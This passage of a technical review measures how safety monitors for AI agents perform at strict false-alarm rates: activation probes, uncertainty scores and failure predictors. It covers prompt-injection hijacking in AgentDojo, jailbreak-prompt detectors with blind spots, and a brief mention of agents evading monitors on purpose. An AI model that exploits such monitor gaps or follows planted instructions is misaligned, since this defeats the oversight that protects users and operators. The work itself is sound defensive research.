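Averaging the model's verdict probabilities with and without reasoning recovered much of the detection rate that reasoning had lost. Suppose that with reasoning, the model gives a safe text and an unsafe one the same 0.99 probability of being unsafe, but without reasoning it gives them 0.30 and 0.80. The averages are about 0.65 and 0.90, so the unsafe text ranks higher. On the COVID-19 questions, QwQ-32B's averaged score caught 79.2% at 1% FPR, more than either mode alone.

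The average helped less on safety detection. At 1% FPR, it beat reasoning alone for all five ordinary models, but it was worse than the immediate verdict for two of them and at most 1.3 points better for the other three. Its advantage over the immediate verdict was mostly in accuracy, which was higher for four of the five. An operator who only needs recall at 1% FPR on a safety task may therefore do just as well with the immediate verdict alone, which avoids running the model in both modes.

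### Harm that scores only moderately high

Some kinds of harmful action score higher than most harmless actions but lower than the few that set the threshold. In this table, half of the harmful actions are mistaken deletions and half are mistaken payments.

| Signal | Harmless actions | Mistaken deletions | Mistaken payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
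| Below 0.6 | 950 | 0 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.99 for deletions, 0.97 for payments and 0.98 for both together. At 1% FPR, the gate catches 45 of the 50 deletions and none of the payments. At 5% FPR, it catches all the deletions and payments, so every payment must score between the two thresholds. Detector B's harmful scores are also tightly bunched, so it misses most of them when a strict threshold falls above the bunch.

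Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond AUROC*, which studies detectors that use a language model's internal signals to recognise prompts meant to get around its safety training. They tested four detectors on four language models with twelve families of such prompts, with thresholds set to give an FPR of 5% on real users' harmless prompts. In 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs, at least one family with fifty or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. At an FPR of 1%, no detector caught more than 42% of prompts on average across the families, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

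For one model, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family but caught only 11% of it at a measured FPR of 5.4%. Normally distributed scores with equal spread and the same AUROC would have given 73%. When the FPR rose to 7.6%, the TPR jumped to 100%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.942 could catch nothing at any FPR up to 5.8%, so this curve is close to the worst that its AUROC allows. Real detectors can come close to the earlier example in which ten harmless actions outscored all the harmful ones.

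Which families a detector missed depended on its reference data, the labelled examples it compares each new prompt with. For one detector, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 reference examples with ones that resembled a family it was missing, then reset the threshold. On one language model, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same number with ordinary harmful examples had almost no effect on detection for that model.

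On another model, the targeted replacement made detection worse. The detection rate fell from 44% to 32% for the family and from an average of 47% to under 10% for the others. Even redrawing the reference set at random, with the test prompts held fixed, made one family's detection rate on that model vary from 0 to 100%.

An uncertainty signal can also miss harmful actions, because models make some mistakes confidently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents false answers that models give with high certainty and repeat across different settings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that stay the same when the model answers again, and suggests that common misconceptions in the training data may cause some of them. A signal based on disagreement between samples ranks such errors among the safest actions. If a tenth of harmful actions were such errors and scored like harmless actions,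 the AUROC could still be as high as 0.95, but no threshold within a strict false-alarm budget would catch more than a few of these errors.

### Better thresholds and better scores

Changing the threshold fixes none of these failures at a fixed false-alarm budget. The threshold at 1% FPR is already as low as the budget allows, and raising it never catches more harm. A larger budget can help a great deal if the missed harm scores just below the threshold, as in the jump from 11% to 100%. But it also means more reviews, and with the extreme detector in the table, the operator must accept either all 60 false alarms or none.

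Using a separate threshold for each type of action is equivalent to using a better score, one that includes information about the type. In the example with the nightly jobs, a gate could stop those jobs only above 0.99 and everything else above 0.6. This raises the same alarms as a single threshold on a new score, the signal minus the threshold for that action's type. Separate thresholds can be easy to set up, but the gate will miss most real accidents in the nightly jobs. Each type also needs its own calibration data, with at least 299 harmless scores if the operator wants 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

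When harmless actions get many of a probe's highest scores, the natural fix is to train the probe on more varied data. The operator can label the nightly jobs as harmless and retrain it. A likelihood score has no training step of its own, so the operator has to change the formula, for instance by counting only the tokens that name the action's target.

The variety of harmful examples matters too. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, a linear probe separated its own reference examples very well in cross-validation but had large gaps in detection on families absent from those examples. Adding examples of a missed family may help, but the evaluator should then measure every other family again, as the experiment with the reference data shows.

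If a model is as confident in its errors as in its correct verdicts, the score has to use other information, such as the model's immediate verdict. Chegini and colleagues also tried telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one safety collection, this raised recall at 1% FPR from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Immediate verdicts still did better overall.

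A second signal is most useful when it catches what the main one misses, which doesn't require a high AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues included a simple baseline that measures how improbable a text is. On one language model, its average AUROC over the twelve families was 0.574, barely better than chance. But at a 1% false-alarm budget, it caught every prompt in one family, while another detector with an average AUROC of 0.935 caught none of them.

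An operator can combine two such detectors by giving each one half of the false-alarm budget and stopping any action that either one flags. The combined FPR is then at most 1%, but each detector has to run at a stricter threshold. Detector A's detection rate would drop from 30% to 22%, so the combination would catch more harmful actions than A alone with the full budget only if the second detector caught more than about a tenth of those A misses at the stricter threshold.

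Combining two signals won't help if neither contains the information. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), token entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 at detecting errors on the instruction-tuned models shown, and a likelihood-based score reached 0.622 at best, but a probe on the same models' activations separated flawed samples from clean ones well. An operator with access to the activations should switch to the probe in such a case. Reading the highest-scoring harmless actions and computing the TPR separately for each kind of harm helps in choosing a repair, because the same low TPR at 1% FPR can come from twenty harmless nightly jobs that score high or from fifty mistaken payments that score low.

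## How uncertainty signals and monitors for agents score at low false-alarm rates

As Gao observes, researchers commonly summarise an activation monitor by its AUROC, accuracy or gain over a simple text classifier. A few studies of agents and tool-using models also provide a detection rate at a known false-alarm rate, either because the researchers fixed a threshold and counted alarms, or because their published figures are detailed enough to calculate one.

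### Wrong function calls

Ye and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. In 400 of the requests, the model has one function available and needs to call it once. The other 600 include functions the model doesn't need, require several calls, or both. A call counts as correct if it matches the reference answer after parsing. They left out calls that Python cannot parse, 3.4% on average, because a call that never runs cannot do irreversible damage.

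They then treat each score as a detector of wrong calls and describe AUROC as the most appropriate metric for this. The values below are averages over the eight models, on all 1,000 requests together.

| Uncertainty score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the whole call | 0.76 |
| Likelihood of the meaningful tokens only | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping calls with identical text | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping calls that parse the same way | 0.74 |
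| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its call | 0.68 |
| Number of tokens in the call | 0.61 |

The meaningful tokens are those with which the model chooses a function, a parameter, a value, or whether to make another call. The rest, such as an equals sign the format requires, add only noise. Dropping them raised the average AUROC slightly, but a significance test across the eight models showed no systematic gain.

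Semantic entropy needs ten extra samples and still did worse than a likelihood score that needs none. Models assign much higher probabilities to the tokens of function calls than to those of ordinary answers, with an average of 0.97 against 0.71 on a set of factual questions. Ten sampled calls formed 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for the factual questions. In one example, a model added an unrequested year to a call about a sculpture by Rodin, and every sampled call repeated the mistake, so the semantic entropy was zero and missed the error. The likelihood score at least reflects that the model gave the word "year" a probability below one.

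Ye and colleagues pool the four groups of requests because a deployed system would apply one threshold to all of them, and a signal that ranks well within each group can rank badly across the mixture. Here the pooled figures were about as good as the separate ones.

Ye and colleagues also report how accuracy changes when the system uses the best score to withhold the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty. On the hardest group, which combines unneeded functions with several calls, accuracy rises from 79% to 86%. On the easiest, it rises from just under 92% to 96%. They conclude that the effect is far from marginal, which is right for a system that can decline to answer without much harm.

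Those accuracies are averages over models, so they give only a rough operating point. Of 100 calls in the hardest group, 21 are wrong. After the system withholds 30 calls, about 10 of the remaining 70 (14%) are wrong. It has therefore stopped about 11 of the 21 wrong calls and about 19 of the 79 right ones, a TPR of about 53% at an FPR of about 24%. A gate with that FPR would stop more than 450 of 1,990 harmless actions a week.

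The TPR at a strict false-alarm budget has to be estimated from the AUROC. If the scores of right and wrong calls were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.78 would mean a TPR of about 11% at 1% FPR, 29% at 5% and 42% at 10%. But the scores may not be distributed this way, and a concave ROC curve with the same area could have a TPR anywhere from 2% to 57% at 1% FPR. The models got fewer than 900 of the 1,000 calls right on average, so a direct measurement at 1% FPR would allow at most eight or nine false alarms per model. That is enough to distinguish a TPR of 2% from one of 57%, but not much closer values.

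Rankings can change well before the budget gets that strict. At a rejection rate of 30%, semantic entropy with the better grouping scores 0.43 on a measure of how much rejection improves accuracy, against 0.40 for the plain likelihood of the call, even though semantic entropy has the lower AUROC. The likelihood of the meaningful tokens beats both, at 0.44.

One part of the study is closer to a gate's job. It uses a further 240 requests in which the only function on offer cannot do what the user wants, so the model should make no call. Ye and colleagues kept the cases where a model made a call anyway (37 to 215, depending on the model) and counted them all as wrong. Adding these cases to the pool raised the AUROC of the best score to 0.80, so calls that should not have been made seem at least as easy to detect as calls with a wrong argument.

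### Activation monitors with locked thresholds

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, takes the step that Ye and colleagues leave out. It covers four settings, each with its own kind of positive case:

- *Models Under Pressure* is a collection of inputs, some of which describe high-stakes situations. The monitor has to recognise those.
- In a refusal-prediction task that Gao calls LASR, the monitor has to predict, before a small Llama model writes anything, whether it will refuse the request.
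- AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns. The monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry them out.
- ST-WebAgentBench has an agent operate SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, in a browser. The monitor has to predict whether the task will fail.

For each setting, Gao built a text monitor that reads only the visible text, a probe on the model's activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The text monitors use word statistics and, in every setting but the first, forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the same text. He trained the monitors on one set of cases and fixed the thresholds on another, using the order-statistic rule to stay within false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence. He then ran the monitors on the test cases once.

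| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: actual FPR | 5% budget: TPR | 10% budget: actual FPR | 10% budget: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Hijacked agent, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 58% |
| Hijacked agent, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Failed browser tasks, joint | 0.871 | no threshold | | no threshold | |

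Gao decided in advance that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% of positives at both budgets, and none of the monitors did. He stresses that the 80% is his project's own requirement, not a general standard.

The joint monitor in the first row has an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of positives at the 5% budget, and much of that apparent weakness comes from a small calibration set. Gao had 69 harmless inputs to calibrate on, so the rule placed the threshold at the highest score among them, which gives an average FPR of 1.4%. On the test set, the threshold flagged just 0.7% of harmless inputs. At that FPR, a monitor with the same AUROC and normally distributed scores of equal spread would catch about 48% of positives, so the joint monitor does better at strict thresholds than its AUROC suggests. Its threshold for the 10% budget had an actual FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 74%, so at a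 true FPR of 5% it would catch at least 74% of the positives in this test set.

The refusal monitor was calibrated on 372 harmless requests, and its safety margin accounts for less of the lost detection. Setting the threshold at the nominal 5%, without that margin, would have raised detection only from 72% to 75%. The rest of the gap comes from the scores themselves, since some refusals look like compliance when the monitor reads the model. Gao also found that 207 of the 969 test requests had appeared in the benchmark's official training set. On the other 762, the joint monitor did almost as well, with a TPR of 71% at an actual FPR of 2.1%.

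These two settings also show that AUROC can change little even when detection at strict thresholds improves a lot. On high-stakes inputs, the text monitor has an AUROC of 0.940, only 0.017 below the joint monitor. At the 5% budget, the text monitor catches 38% of positives and the joint monitor catches 64%, a difference with a 95% interval of 15 to 43 points. Part of this gap is explained by the text monitor's slightly lower actual FPR, 0.3% against 0.7%. At the 10% budget, the difference shrinks to 8 points, and its interval includes zero.

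### The hijacked agent

AgentDojo is the hardest of the four and the most like real agent work. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempts each case ten times with some randomness, and the monitor reads the model's activations at the first request after the planted text arrives. A case counts as a false alarm if any attempt that stayed safe scores above the threshold, and as a detection if any attempt that went on to serve the attacker scores above it. This scoring suits a system that may retry a task but reviews each task only once.

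At the 5% budget, the probe that reads the last token caught 2 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and the joint monitor caught 1. At the 10% budget, the joint monitor caught 22 but raised false alarms on 15 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, twice the budgeted rate. The probe alone raised 14 false alarms, an overshoot that, as noted earlier, is very unlikely to be chance.

In the audit, a secondary monitor that averages activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases. These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas the detection count compares cases, each represented by its highest score. Gao notes this and leaves the monitor out of his plot of AUROC against detection for that reason. The joint monitor, with a per-case AUROC of 0.799, gives a fairer comparison. Normal scores with equal spread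 and that AUROC would catch roughly 19% of cases at an FPR of 2%, which is about the FPR that the 5% threshold should give on average. The joint monitor caught 3%, with an exact interval that ends at 14%, so the shortfall is real but smaller than the secondary monitor's figures suggest.

The task itself may cause part of the difficulty. In 31 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, other attempts at the same case stayed safe. The monitor reads the agent before it has responded to the planted text, when safe and unsafe attempts at a case may look nearly the same and chance may determine which become unsafe. If so, a threshold low enough to flag the unsafe attempts will usually flag safe attempts at the same case too. A gate that reads the proposed action, one step later, wouldn't have this problem.

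The results depend heavily on the choice of unit. When Gao recalculated with only the first attempt at each case, the text monitor caught 36% of positives at the 5% budget. With the first three attempts it caught 19%, with five 9% and with all ten 5%. The number of positive cases also changes, from 14 to 38, so the four rates don't measure the same quantity. When he scored each of the ten attempts on its own, the text monitor's TPR at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt.

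Averages over tasks also hide differences between the applications the agent uses, which is how AgentDojo groups its tasks. At the 5% budget, every detection came from the tasks on Slack, the workplace chat program, and so did both of the text monitor's false alarms. The text monitor's FPR was under 3% overall but 14% on Slack, almost three times the budget. It flagged nothing in the other applications.

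### Twenty-three harmless templates

In the browser setting, Gao counted all runs built from the same task template as one case, which left 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. That was too few for the order-statistic rule to find a threshold for either budget, so the monitor abstained. The smallest budget that 23 cases can support at 95% confidence is about 12%. If Gao had counted rows instead, the test set alone would have had 2,237 pre-action readings from 173 runs, and a threshold chosen from readings like those would have looked precise. The activation probe's AUROC of 0.874 in this setting measures how well it ranks cases, but doesn't show whether a usable threshold exists.

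Gao also retrained the refusal probe to maximise partial AUROC over FPRs from 0 to 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 78% to 81% and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, so someone choosing between the two probes by AUROC would have picked the worse gate. The experiment is weak evidence for the training method, because Gao had seen the test results before trying it, and a second version aimed at the 5% budget had a TPR of 57%, compared with 72% for the original.

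The audit has other limits. Two of the four settings reuse benchmarks whose results Gao had inspected earlier. He planned the other two in advance, but their test sets fell just short of his minimum size (38 positive cases instead of 40, and 28 harmless templates instead of 29). Both planned settings use one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo covers one kind of attack. Gao picked the settings from a longer list of attempts that was not a random sample, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often monitors fail in general. He also didn't measure the burden of reviews or blocked actions. Reading the activations adds almost no overhead (he measured no detectable delay for single requests), which makes a probe attractive as a first filter even where it adds little information beyond what a text monitor provides.

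### Alarms that come too late

Gao credits *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) with showing earlier that a monitor can rank well and still give no usable warning. After each step of a run, the *PrefixGuard* monitor estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next few steps, and it raises an alarm the first time the estimate passes a threshold. It learns from past runs labeled only as successes or failures, with no label for the step where things went wrong. The data are about 60,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer service with tools), SkillsBench (coding) and TerminalBench (command-line work).

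Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 10% of successful calibration runs raise an alarm, and measure the share of failed runs that raise one (the true positive rate, or TPR). They use several warning horizons, from about the next step to the end of the run. In the paper's September revision, the average TPR over the horizons ranges from 56% to 93% across the four benchmarks.

A simpler baseline, a neural network that sees only which tool each step used and whether it worked, caught between 81% and 100% of failed runs on three of the benchmarks at the same budget, but only just before the runs ended, when there was almost nothing left to save. Averaged over horizons, all the baselines had at most 12% of a run remaining when the alarm came, compared with 15% to 39% for PrefixGuard. On detection rate alone, the simpler baseline would rank level with PrefixGuard or ahead of it.

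The May 2026 version breaks this down further for a horizon of three steps. Its main ranking measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Random scores would get an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which here is the share of steps close to a failure. The last column counts only alarms raised before the monitor's own warning window, which is the last few steps of the run.

| Benchmark | AUPRC | AUPRC of random scores | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs with an early alarm |
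|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.900 | 0.363 | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.696 | 0.089 | 8.9% | 19.2% |
| SkillsBench | 0.533 | 0.092 | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench | 0.557 | 0.070 | 10.1% | 17.8% |

The monitor caught 95% of failed SkillsBench runs and 97% of failed TerminalBench runs when alarms at any point in a run counted. It caught 29% of failed runs on WebArena, where its AUPRC was highest.

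On WebArena, for example, a monitor can get a high AUPRC by telling the end of a failed run from its beginning, which is close to counting steps. The AUPRC compares steps, and its negatives include every step of a failed run that is more than three steps from the end. Only 8% of runs succeed, so if successful runs are as long and as common in the test set as elsewhere, about seven in eight negatives come from failed runs. A false-alarm budget measured on successful runs instead tests whether the monitor can separate failed runs from successful ones. The small number of successes also makes the FPR imprecise, since the test set would contain about forty of them and an FPR of 7.9% amounts to three runs.

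The other figures may be inflated because the runs come from 17 agent programs and 39 models, some far weaker than others. On TerminalBench validation data, a score based only on the identity of the agent and model had an AUPRC of 0.170, higher than the 0.138 of one compact version of the monitor that tracked what the agent did. This identity signal doesn't help an operator who runs a single agent.

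For comparison, Huang and colleagues gave a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the run so far and asked it for the probability of failure. On τ²-Bench, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.83 over 200 steps. At the natural threshold of 0.5, it flagged 17 of the 19 steps that were close to a failure, but also 42% of the others. On WebArena, it flagged 98% of the steps close to a failure and 96% of the rest. On these data, a monitor that used such estimates without calibration would interrupt a large share of steps on τ²-Bench and nearly all of them on WebArena.

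### What the monitors were looking for

None of these studies uses harmful mispredictions as its positive class, though some come closer than others.

| Positive class | Study | Relation to a harmful misprediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function call | Ye and colleagues | Overlaps: many wrong calls do no harm, and some correct ones do |
| High-stakes input | Gao | None: it describes the situation and involves no error |
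| Refusal | Gao | None: the model declines to act |
| Planted instruction carried out | Gao | Overlaps: the agent is deceived, but may know what its action will do |
| Failed browser task | Gao | Overlaps: failure need not do damage |
| Failed run | Huang and colleagues | Overlaps: failure need not do damage |

Wrong function calls are an imperfect stand-in for actions whose consequences the agent mispredicts. In both cases the score comes before the action and concerns the agent's own mistake, but a reference answer can only check whether the call is the one the user asked for. When the developer's coding agent deleted his live files by following folder links, it was wrong about what the old test copy contained. If a benchmark had asked for a call to delete that copy, the agent's call would have matched the reference answer, and Ye and colleagues' method would have counted it as correct.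 Their requests are also single exchanges in which nothing runs, so no call has consequences to mispredict.

Recognising high-stakes inputs is different from predicting mistakes, but a gate could use it to apply a stricter threshold to actions where a mistake would be serious. Used alone, such a monitor would stop actions that look dangerous whether or not the agent was about to make a mistake, and most of those stops would be needless. The 64% detection rate at an FPR of 0.7% is therefore not the share of accidents a gate would prevent.

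A hijacked agent's action is closer to a harmful misprediction, since it would do harm and the user didn't want it. The invoice with a fraudster's bank details, in the table of ten actions at the start, is a similar harmful misprediction. But an agent following planted instructions may correctly predict what its action will do, such as send a file to a certain address, and be wrong only about who gave the order. There is then no particular reason for an uncertainty signal to rise. The hijacked-agent setting also produced the lowest detection rates in Gao's audit.

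Task failure is the most plentiful kind of label but perhaps the least reliable guide to harm. A successful run can do damage along the way, while a run that fails to fix a bug usually leaves things as they were. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they checked 359 runs from the retail part of τ²-Bench against five rules for using the shop's tools. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successful, 21 (8%) broke at least one rule. Failure labels count these runs as harmless, so an alarm on one would be a false alarm against a 10% budget, even though a shop owner might want that alarm.

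Detection rates for unforeseen harm could well be lower than most of the figures above. A refusal depends almost entirely on the model, which the monitor can read, but the consequence of a deletion depends on the disk. Gao proves that a model's activations can't contain information missing from the text it has read, because they are a fixed function of that text. If nothing in the transcript shows that a folder is a link, no probe can learn it from the activations at any false-alarm budget. A probe can still be useful when the transcript contains a clue that the agent has overlooked, because a small probe may pick up in the activations what a text classifier would need far more data to find. These results don't show how many harmful mispredictions are of that kind.

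Measuring it would take labels that these benchmarks don't have. Someone would have to record what the agent expected each action to do, run the action in a copy of the environment, and mark the cases where the result was worse than the agent expected. Work at a 1% FPR exists for other targets. Gao cites *SLEIGHT-Bench* (2026), in which capable monitors that read an agent's transcript still have blind spots at that rate. But that benchmark covers agents that evade monitoring on purpose rather than agents that fail to foresee a result.

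According to Gao, *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic that predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.94 can still lower an agent's success rate when the system acts on its predictions.
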